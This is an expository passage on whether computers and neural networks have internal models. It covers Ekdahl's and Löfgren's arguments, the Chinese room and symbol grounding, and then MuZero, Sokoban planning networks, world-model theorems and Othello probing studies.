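Ekdahl's example is an underground railway, where the stations form the domain and the relation is "is connected to". On the office floor with the two delivery robots, the six junctions form the domain, and the same relation holds for fourteen ordered pairs because each of the seven stretches of corridor runs both ways. The sentence "every junction is connected to at least two others" is true in this structure. So in the logician's sense, the building is a model of the statements in the robot's table, not the other way around.

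Sentences can have more than one model. Ekdahl uses two axioms of arithmetic to show this:

S(x) = S(y) → x = y

¬∃x (S(x) = 0)

On the usual reading, S(x) is the number after x. The first axiom then means that two numbers with the same successor are the same number, and the second means that zero does not come after any number. But Ekdahl points out that the first could also mean that two people with the same security number are the same person. He suggests that the second could mean that everybody has DNA.

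These readings are a bit loose, because S has to take one member of the domain to another, and a person's security number isn't a person. An endless queue works better. Let 0 be the person at the front and S(x) the person directly behind x. The first axiom means that if the same person stands directly behind x and y, then x and y are the same person. The second means that nobody has the front person directly behind them. The queue has to be endless because otherwise the last person would have no S(x).

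Ekdahl makes the same point about a program that calculates the speed of a falling sphere from the formula

v = √(2gh),

where h is the height of the fall and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 20-metre tower the answer is about 19.8 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. But the formula also gives the ideal speed of water leaving a hole 20 metres below the surface of a tank. The program would run identically in either case, and nothing in it determines whether it is about a sphere or about water.

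So far Ekdahl is right. Symbols and the rules for manipulating them don't by themselves determine what the symbols stand for.

### Why a language can't fully describe itself

Löfgren, who also worked at Lund, made the claim about language in *Towards system* (1988). Löfgren's thesis of *linguistic complementarity* is that every language consists of descriptions and the processes that interpret them, and that nobody can completely describe a language using only its own sentences.

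Suppose someone writes down "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the street is wet." Someone still has to draw the conclusion that the street is wet. Adding a sentence stating that the conclusion follows from the other two doesn't help, because someone would have to apply that sentence too. Löfgren makes this point about formal systems, where a rule of inference has to remain a real process and axioms can't entirely replace it.

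He finds further support in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Suppose a language could define "true" for all its own sentences, so that "snow is white" counts as true exactly when snow is white. If the language is rich enough to talk about its own sentences, it also contains a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". That sentence would be true exactly when it isn't true, which is a contradiction, so such a language can't define its own truth. A richer language can define truth for the first one, but not for its own sentences.

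Languages can still describe parts of themselves. Löfgren gives the example "this sentence contains precisely fortyfive letters", which is true. He presents his general thesis as a hypothesis. The theorems of Tarski and Gödel are about formal languages, while he applies his thesis to every language, including natural languages and the genetic language of DNA.

### Outside the program but inside the computer

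Even if Löfgren is right, Ekdahl's conclusion doesn't follow. A system can have an interpretation process without being able to describe it completely. A child who speaks Swedish understands Swedish sentences but can't explain how she does it, in Swedish or any other language. Löfgren's biological example shows the same thing. A virus injects its DNA into a bacterium, and the bacterium, not the DNA, contains the process that reads the DNA and makes new viruses.

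Ekdahl grants something similar about computers. He writes that a computer's action is an act of interpretation, which nobody can reduce to sentences in the given language. The running computer therefore has something that the program lacks. But he then argues that because the interpretation process lies outside the program, no computer can adequately simulate a system that interprets signs. This would follow only if the computer were nothing more than its program. In a footnote, he says he won't distinguish between a formal system, a computer and a Turing machine, which is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Treating them as the same is harmless when the question is what a computer can calculate, but risky when the question is what a computer has, because computers have physical properties, such as weight, that formal systems lack.

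Ekdahl could answer that a computer interprets instructions only by turning numbers into other numbers, which is very different from taking a number to stand for a corridor. This is a good point, but it doesn't depend on linguistic complementarity. Programs can describe very well how programs are carried out. As Löfgren explains, a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, and a computable formula describes how it does so. Programmers rely on this when they write an interpreter for a programming language in that same language. Löfgren argues that the difficulty for programming languages lies in the opposite process, in which a programmer with only partial knowledge of something arrives at a program that describes it.

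Ekdahl also argues that people know the interpretation of an artificial system, such as a gearbox, before they build it, so "no surprises are to be expected". This is true of the designer's model, but Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the predictive modelling that designers do when they build a system from the modelling that happens inside the system as it runs. The heating timer relies entirely on the designer's forecast. The designer of Davidsson's agent decides that squares can be free or blocked, but the agent's sensors detect which squares are blocked in a particular maze. Ekdahl's claim about surprises also fits poorly with a remark by Gödel, which Ekdahl himself quotes, that no general procedure can predict what a Turing machine will do.

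### Do people have models, then?

Löfgren's thesis applies to people as much as to computers. Ekdahl accepts this and writes that "we are imprisoned in our own language". If a system had to describe its own interpretation process completely to have a model, people would have no models either. So Ekdahl needs another difference between people and computers.

One candidate is that the mind is not a formal system, as the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose argued later. Gödel had shown that for any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the system can't prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the system can't. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can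 generally prove that conditional statement too. Nobody has shown that people can always tell whether a complicated system is consistent. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about what computers can prove, that wouldn't settle whether a computer's symbols mean anything to it.

The fact that formal descriptions have many models doesn't separate brains from computers either. Suppose neuroscientists wrote equations for everything that happens in a person's brain while she thinks about a corridor. Those equations would have other models too, perhaps including a system of water pipes. She would still be thinking about a corridor, because the equations are a description of her brain, not the brain itself. The same distinction holds between a robot and a formal description of it.

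### Can a computer learn?

In 2001 Ekdahl gave another argument against computers having models. To use a model, a system has to be able to describe its surroundings in terms of how it perceives them. This requires *induction*, drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Ekdahl claims that induction is not recursively describable, which means that no algorithm can carry it out. He concludes that computers can't have models or genuinely learn, despite what machine learning researchers believe. Löfgren likewise holds that description is essentially inductive, because people can observe only some of a thing's properties and have to infer the rest.

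In the ordinary sense of the word, however, simple programs can do induction. Take the heating controller that stores a warming rate of two degrees an hour. The family installs better windows, and on the next three mornings the controller records rates of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.5 degrees. It averages them and stores 2.5. To raise the room from 16 to 20 degrees by seven, it now needs

4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 hours,

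so it starts the boiler at 5:24. The controller has used three past mornings to predict the fourth, and nobody told it the new rate.

Ekdahl's claim is much more plausible if induction means a method that works for every possible pattern. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a simple proof that no algorithm can learn every pattern, even if the patterns are limited to those a computer can generate. For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of zeros and ones, we can construct a series in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every digit wrong, though a computer can generate the series by running the program and reversing each prediction.

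In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method that avoids this problem, but only because no computer can run it exactly. It takes every program that would produce the observations so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving shorter programs more weight. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so a ten-bit program counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one. The predictions eventually become accurate for any series that a computer can generate. A computer can't run the method exactly because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce the right output.

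A computer can run a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. This version will miss some patterns, but a learner can be useful without finding them all. There is also no evidence that people can learn every pattern a computer can generate, so if genuine learning required that, people might not be genuine learners either.

Ekdahl could still object that the programmer has done the hard part. The heating controller can change its figure for the warming rate, but it could never come up with the idea of a warming rate. He describes learning as making order out of disorder, and the controller starts with a good deal of order. This is a reasonable criticism of the controller, but it doesn't show that no program can form new categories. People don't start from nothing either, because evolution has given them senses and brains that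 pick out some patterns more easily than others.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a better-known argument for a similar conclusion in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

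Searle and Ekdahl both argue from the difference between the form of symbols and their meaning. Searle's argument has the advantage that it doesn't accidentally apply to people. He thought that brains are machines that produce understanding through their particular biology, as stomachs produce digestion. He accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too, but denied that any machine could understand just by running the right program. But his argument depends heavily on an intuition about the Chinese room, and critics have questioned that intuition in several ways.

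According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head could then hold two sets of mental states, one that understands Chinese and one that understands only English. This sounds odd, but Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule it out, just as a Chinese speaker can understand Chinese although no single nerve cell in her brain does. The reply shows a gap in Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think that the system understands Chinese.

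In the *brain simulator reply*, a program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that he could do the same by opening and closing valves in an enormous network of water pipes, without understanding anything. People who already think the pattern of activity matters will disagree with him about the pipes. The *other minds reply* is that people judge from behaviour whether others understand Chinese, so they should judge the room the same way. But behaviour is only evidence of understanding, and people have further evidence about each other because they are built alike.

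The *robot reply* is the most relevant to Davidsson's agent. According to this reply, if the computer controlled a robot with a camera to see Chinese restaurants and legs to walk into them, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process those by the rules too, without knowing that they came from a camera or that his answers moved the robot's legs.

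### Connecting symbols to the world

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, took up this problem in 1990 and called it the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed that a system should connect some basic symbols to its ability to recognise things with its senses, and then build other symbols from these. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could use the description "a zebra is a horse with stripes" to recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

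Other philosophers have suggested that the right causal links are enough to give a symbol its content. This would answer Ekdahl's point that a program can have many models. The plan robot's table would also fit connections between airports, but the table doesn't change if an airline cancels a flight. If builders close a corridor, the sensor responds, the program deletes an entry, and the robot takes another route. The airport reading fits the pattern of numbers in the table, but not what causes them to change or what effects they have.

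Causal links aren't enough to explain what an entry means, because a system has to be able to make mistakes. Suppose a parked trolley sets off the same sensor, so the program deletes the entry for a corridor that is open. We would naturally say that the table is now wrong. But if an entry meant whatever caused it, the missing entry would mean "closed corridor or parked trolley", and the table would be right. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan therefore appeal to function. A state can misrepresent if its function is to indicate one thing but it responds to another, just as a heart can fail to pump blood even though that is its function.

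In animals, such jobs can come from natural selection or from learning. In the plan robot, the engineer gives the sensor its job, so Ekdahl can repeat that the interpretation lies outside the machine. That argument would be harder to make about a robot that started with a meaningless signal and learned, by failing to get through, to treat it as a sign of a closed corridor. The signal's job would then come from the robot's own history rather than from an engineer, much as Colwill and Rescorla's rats learned from experience what a light or a noise meant for the lever.

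Searle would say that even this robot only processes signals, which still mean nothing to it. Theories of grounding offer an account of what a symbol is about, and some philosophers think there is nothing more to explain. Others think a symbol can mean something to a system only if the system is conscious. That view requires a theory of which systems are conscious, which Ekdahl's theorems about formal languages don't provide.

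### What the robot can still do

On the functional reading, it matters very little who is right about this. Davidsson's robot avoids the dead end because it can run its rules on a representation of the maze before it moves. If Ekdahl is right, the representation is a description that means nothing to the robot, but the robot still goes south. A reactive robot without the world model gets stuck, and that difference needs an explanation whatever the missing component is called.

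Ekdahl's claim about learning is easier to check by observing what programs do. Ordinary programs learn from examples to recognise handwriting or filter unwanted email, using patterns that nobody wrote down for them. Ekdahl could reply that this isn't genuine learning, but to keep his claim testable, he would have to name something that people can learn from experience and no computer could, however much experience it had.

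## Game-playing networks trained by reward

Davidsson built a world model into his agent, and anyone who read the design could point to it. It is harder to tell whether a *neural network* contains one. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time so that the network earns more reward. Nobody decides what the individual weights stand for. Engineers call the training *model-based* if the program learns to predict what its actions lead to and uses those predictions, and *model-free* if it has no separate model to learn. Because both terms describe the training method, they can be a poor guide to what the program learned. The best-studied examples are MuZero, which is model-based, and a model-free network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

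### How MuZero plans

The company DeepMind had already built AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs the rules of the game for its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which searches in a similar way but has to learn from play what its moves lead to. It has three parts:

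- The *representation function* turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and estimates how well the game will go from there (the value) and how suitable each action is (the policy).

To choose a move, MuZero applies the representation function once, then works only with hidden states. It repeatedly picks a possible action and computes the next hidden state until it reaches a state it has not yet examined. It then passes the estimated value of that state back along the path. It repeats this search 800 times for each move in a board game and 50 times in an Atari video game, and is most likely to play the move it has tried most often.

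Along the way, it always picks the action with the highest score on the formula

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far after that action, P is the probability that the policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it here, and N is how often the search has tried any action here. The constant c is about 1.25. Suppose there are two moves. The policy gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. The search has tried the first 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and the second once, with a value of 0.6. The first move scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.95 × 4/16 ≈ 0.80 and the second 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 4/2 ≈ 0.73. The search therefore tries the first move again, although the second has looked better so far.

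To train, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played and runs its dynamics function for five steps with the actions it took. At each step, the training procedure compares the predicted reward with the real reward, and the policy with how often the search tried each action. It compares the value with the final result in board games, or in Atari with the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. It never compares the hidden state with the real board, so the program can, as Schrittwieser and colleagues write, "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

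The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model *value-equivalent*, because it only has to give the right rewards, values and policies. This is a practical response to the frame problem that Riegler raised. A MuZero-style delivery robot could ignore the colour of the walls without being told to, because predicting the colour wouldn't help it predict rewards, values or policies. But it might also lose a fact that doesn't affect the score now and becomes important later.

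MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games without being given their rules. It set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the best earlier model-free program in 42 of them. In Go, its search worked as well as AlphaZero's search with the true rules, even when both had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, searching longer helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it chose moves from its policy without looking ahead.

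### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

A program may play well with a model that is accurate only for the way it usually plays. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in 80 MuZero programs trained for the study on three simpler games: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers gave each model a sequence of actions, added up the rewards it predicted, and compared the sum with the total from the real game.

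When the actions came from the program's usual play, the predictions were almost perfect over short stretches but grew steadily worse over longer ones, even though no test went beyond the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four actions in the other two games. Errors tended to be larger for sequences the program was less likely to choose.

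The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the better strategies that the same programs learned later. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft games. This is a serious weakness in a planner, because a search can't discover a better strategy if the model fails to predict that it will earn more reward.

He and colleagues therefore tested how well a search could do with the model alone. They replaced the value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that good estimates couldn't make up for bad predictions. In one condition the policy still guided the search through P in the formula, and in the other P was the same for every action.

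| Game | Learned model without the policy's guidance | Learned model with the policy's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Worked to some extent, but much worse than the true rules | Better than the policy alone, though far short of the true rules |
| Spacecraft landing | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, though far short of the true rules |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

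The policy was meant to save time by directing the search towards promising moves. It also kept the search to actions the model predicted fairly accurately, and in the pole game the researchers confirmed that the model made smaller prediction errors when the policy guided the search. So MuZero does look ahead, but mostly along paths close to the ones it already takes.

He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding new strategies. That may be less true in Go, where a hundredfold longer search was still worthwhile, but the policy guided those searches too. The findings also may not apply to MuZero's successors, because He and colleagues excluded programs that add certain training objectives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes one such program,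 EfficientZero, which is also penalised in training when the hidden state it predicts differs from the one it computes after the action.

MuZero would probably do badly on the revaluation test. When the accounts office moved, the plan robot had to change only one label, because it stored the layout separately from the destination. In MuZero, the same function predicts both the reward and the next hidden state, and the hidden state needn't record an outcome's identity separately from its value. If an experimenter changed the value of an outcome without changing anything on the screen, MuZero would have no label to correct. It would have to collect some rewards that were lower than it predicted and retrain on them, much as an animal with cached values does.

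### Planning in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless push can make the level impossible to complete. Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The network earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan.

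The network is *recurrent*, so activity from one step of computation feeds into the next. It keeps the layout of the board, with a patch of activity for every square. Small sets of weights called *kernels* determine how activity at one square affects its neighbours, and the network uses the same kernels everywhere on the board.

Six years later, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a particular fact from the network's activity. For each square, the probes read from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction a box would next leave it. Together, the results for all squares give a route for the player and a route for each box.

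A probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity so that it represented a different plan, and the player's behaviour changed as well. They regard their results as the first evidence from inside a model-free network that such networks can learn to plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained part of the mechanism. They found that the network stores its plan in "path channels", each of which covers the whole board and represents one direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The kernels between these channels encode how each action changes a position. For example, a push to the right moves the box one square, so activity spreads one square to the right. The researchers describe the kernels as part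 of a learned transition model.

A simplified case shows how a plan grows. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a row and its target is the seventh. The box has to leave squares one to six by moving right. Activity in the "right" channel starts at both ends:

| Step of computation | Extended from the box | Extended from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1 | Square 6 |
| 2 | Squares 1 and 2 | Squares 6 and 5 |
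| 3 | Squares 1, 2 and 3 | Squares 6, 5 and 4 |

The two halves meet after three steps, whereas a plan that grew only from the box would have needed six. If there were a wall on square four, the network would put negative values there, the halves couldn't meet, and the plan would have to go around the wall through other channels. Bush and colleagues also noticed that this resembles a search from both ends.

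Plans take several steps to grow, so the network does better with more time to compute. Bush and colleagues found that during training, the plans appeared at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. They also noticed that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gives the network time to compute before it pushes a box.

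Guez's scoring helps to explain why training would favour such behaviour. Ten wasted steps lose 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 points, while completing the level earns 10. If delay had no other penalty, the pacing would make up for those lost points by raising the chance of success by one percentage point. Training programs usually also discount later rewards, so the actual penalty is larger, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that training did encourage the pacing.

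The network does well on the detour test, since each level presents a new arrangement of walls and boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues extended their network to puzzles much larger than those in its training, where memorised solutions would have been useless. The network should also cope with a moved target, because it can build a plan back from the new position, but only if that position appears in its input. The rules for how boxes move are fixed in its kernels, so if boxes began to slide until they hit something, it would presumably need retraining. The plan robot also had to be told about a closed corridor, but it could store the change in its table.

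The Sokoban network comes closer than MuZero to reasoning over a model in one respect, because its kernels encode what a push does to a box, wherever the box is. Only MuZero has a component built for such reasoning. That component, the dynamics function, has to predict only what a move does to the score, and it does so unreliably for moves that MuZero seldom makes.

### A theorem about general agents

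Researchers took years to find the plan in one small network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of the world. They were responding in part to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations.

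By a *world model* they mean an approximate transition model, in which each action in each state has a probability of leading to each next state. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent's choice depends only on the goal and on what has happened so far, with no element of chance.

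Goals consist of steps such as "eventually reach the kitchen" and "at the next moment, switch on the dishwasher". An agent may have to complete several steps in order, and a goal may offer alternatives. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. Finally, the agent has a maximum failure rate δ, defined by

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

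If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. The condition applies to every goal up to a certain depth.

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the transition model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens on seven pushes in ten and then swings shut. An outsider doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but she can set it goals. She lets it choose between flashing its left lamp and flashing its right lamp before it pushes the door ten times. If it flashes the left lamp, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it flashes the right lamp, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to choose the lamp that matches the more likely outcome.

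| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right lamp |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right lamp |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left lamp |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left lamp |

The outsider raises k until the robot changes lamps. A perfect robot changes at 7, so she estimates the probability as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, which is true when k is 6 or 7. So it could change lamps at 6, 7 or 8, and her estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

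For a true probability p, goals of depth n and a failure rate δ, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push and each result counts as a step, as does the lamp. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.42/10) ≈ 0.20. With a thousand pushes, it is at most about 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. A fairly capable agent might record a door that opens once in ten thousand pushes as one that never opens.

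Agents that look only one step ahead are another exception. Suppose an agent's goal is to get through either of two doors in its next step. It should choose the door that is more likely to open, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals but cannot pursue longer ones.

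The theorem guaranteed nothing about some of the agents tested, because they completely failed some goals at every depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities of their environment, which was randomly generated with 20 states and five actions. The average error was small and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Twenty states is a very small environment, however, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work for a robot in a real building.

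### A model an outsider can recover

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also state that the theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. This qualification matters for Ekdahl's distinction because his model-based systems reason about their surroundings.

An observer can sometimes work out a quantity from a system that never calculates with it, as the heating timer shows. The timer starts the boiler at five so that a room at 16 degrees reaches 20 by seven. Anyone who knows this, and assumes that the installer set it no earlier than necessary, can calculate that the room warms by (20 − 16) ÷ 2 = 2 degrees an hour. The installer used this rate to set the timer, but the timer itself does not use it.

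The timer has only one goal, so it is very different from a general agent, but the recovery procedure doesn't require much generality either. It uses only the agent's first action for each goal, and only a small set of goals for each probability. The experiment's environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten goals for each combination, an agent could store the 20,000 correct first actions as a list. The outsider could then recover all 2,000 probabilities from an agent that only looked up its actions in that list.

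An agent that could really pursue every goal, however, would have to work out its actions from something more compact than a list, because there would be too many goals to list. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) says the number of goals of depth n grows like 2 to the power of 2^(n × states × actions). With only two states and two actions, that is around 2^16 = 65,536 goals at depth one and 2^256, a 78-digit number, at depth two. The detour test relies on the same reasoning, which is a better argument for a model in use than the theorem itself. It still doesn't establish what that more compact thing is or whether the agent simulates anything with it.

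Cifuentes's own results make the recovery easier and the gap more obvious. One of his proofs uses goals with only two simple alternatives. Suppose the outsider asks the robot to choose between the door opening three times in a row and the door staying shut once. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chances are 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 and 0.3, so a perfect robot chooses the first. If she asks for four openings in a row, the chance falls to 0.24 and the robot switches to the second. From these two choices alone, she can infer that the door's probability of opening lies between about 0.68 and 0.72.

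He also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two such alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so above that limit an agent's choices might carry no information.

Cifuentes's most surprising extension covers agents that can't see what state they are in. Suppose the robot is blind and every place in the building feels the same to it. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually have pushed the stiff door ten times, and the goals set no deadline. It still has to choose the right lamp at the start, so it must have the figure of 0.7 in some form. After that, it can wander without knowing where the door is, and Cifuentes points out that it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. He adds that the result might fail if time counted, or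 if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state. In this example, the robot uses its transition model only to choose a lamp, whereas it would use a floor plan to find its way.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers what must exist inside agents that do well on average at tasks that require predicting the results of actions. If two histories call for clearly different predictions, and such cases come up often enough, the agent's memory must be in different states after them. Such a memory is closer to a model in use, since the agent's choices depend on it. But distinguishing two situations doesn't require working out what would follow from each, and a row of checkpoints could distinguish them.

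*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the theorem's line of research to the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, in which W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues reply that the older proof shows only that such a regulator responds in a fixed way to each state, possibly in the same way to all of them. Their own theorem requires much more of the agent and yields an actual transition model.

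Some later papers cite proofs of this kind without their conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments, cites a 2025 proof as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) adds that the connection holds under formal assumptions about the agent's goals and environment.

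Researchers have to change an agent's model and see what the agent does to find out whether it uses the model, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's plan. Richens and colleagues warn that this can become circular. If researchers count something as a world model only when the agent responds sensibly to changes in it, they may be assuming the ability they want to prove. The warning applies to proofs that a model must exist, but it has less force against an experiment in which the network responded to the altered plan when it could have ignored it and pushed the boxes along the old route.

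## Small networks trained on board games, taxi routes and orbits

The Sokoban network received the whole board at every step, so it never had to work out where the boxes were. Researchers have also trained networks that receive only a sequence, such as the moves of a board game, the turns of a taxi or the positions of a planet. These networks are *transformers*, like those behind today's chatbots but much smaller. A transformer reads a sequence of items, called *tokens*, and gives a probability for each possible next one. Researchers know the rules of the game, the street map and the law of gravity, so they can check whether what the network has learned is correct.

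### Othello from a list of moves

Two people play Othello on 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own discs, then turn the trapped discs over. If black holds A4 and white holds B4 and C4, black can play D4, and B4 and C4 become black. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't work out which moves are legal from the last few moves alone.

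Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary labels, one for each square that is empty at the start. It was not given the board or the rules, or told which squares are next to each other. After training, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

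They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks themselves, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a flexible probe is weaker evidence because it might work out the board from a record of the moves, rather than find the board already represented in the network.

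In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this worry. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. The earlier linear probes for colour had failed because a disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can pick out these two combinations and reject the other two.

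Some of the accuracy is easy to achieve, since copying the moves onto a board without turning over any discs gets many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used such a board to measure how much turning the discs over adds. It concluded that the case for a learned board is strongest when the probes distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's.

Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made about 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it, or 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction that their linear probe had found. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained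 seven language models on the game and reported stronger evidence for a learned board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. If something had been calling out legal moves during your game, and you found that it had two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that exactly matched your board, you would conclude that it was keeping track of the game. The intervention is like swapping one seed for the other kind and then hearing different moves.

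Ekdahl thought that people know the interpretation of an artificial system before they build it. Li and colleagues needed to know what an Othello board was to train the probes, but they had not put a board into the network.

### One rule or many

The network can't update the board after each move, as a person following a list of moves would, because it processes the whole list in eight layers and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating move by move would take about sixty layers. It has to work out the colours some other way.

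In 2024, researchers found a unit in the network that follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". (The player who has just moved is the opponent of the one about to move.) The rule is sometimes wrong, and then the squares take more layers to settle. The network needs a separate rule for the next row down. The researchers' best guess was that the network turns over discs using only a *bag of heuristics*, a large number of unreliable local rules that correct each other, but they couldn't rule out that it also had a general method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used an automatic procedure to continue the search for such rules.

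The Sokoban network, by contrast, uses the same rule for a push at every square. This is partly because its engineers designed it to treat all squares alike, while the Othello network started with 60 unrelated labels.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't use the full board may be enough. However, changing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves it predicted in late positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

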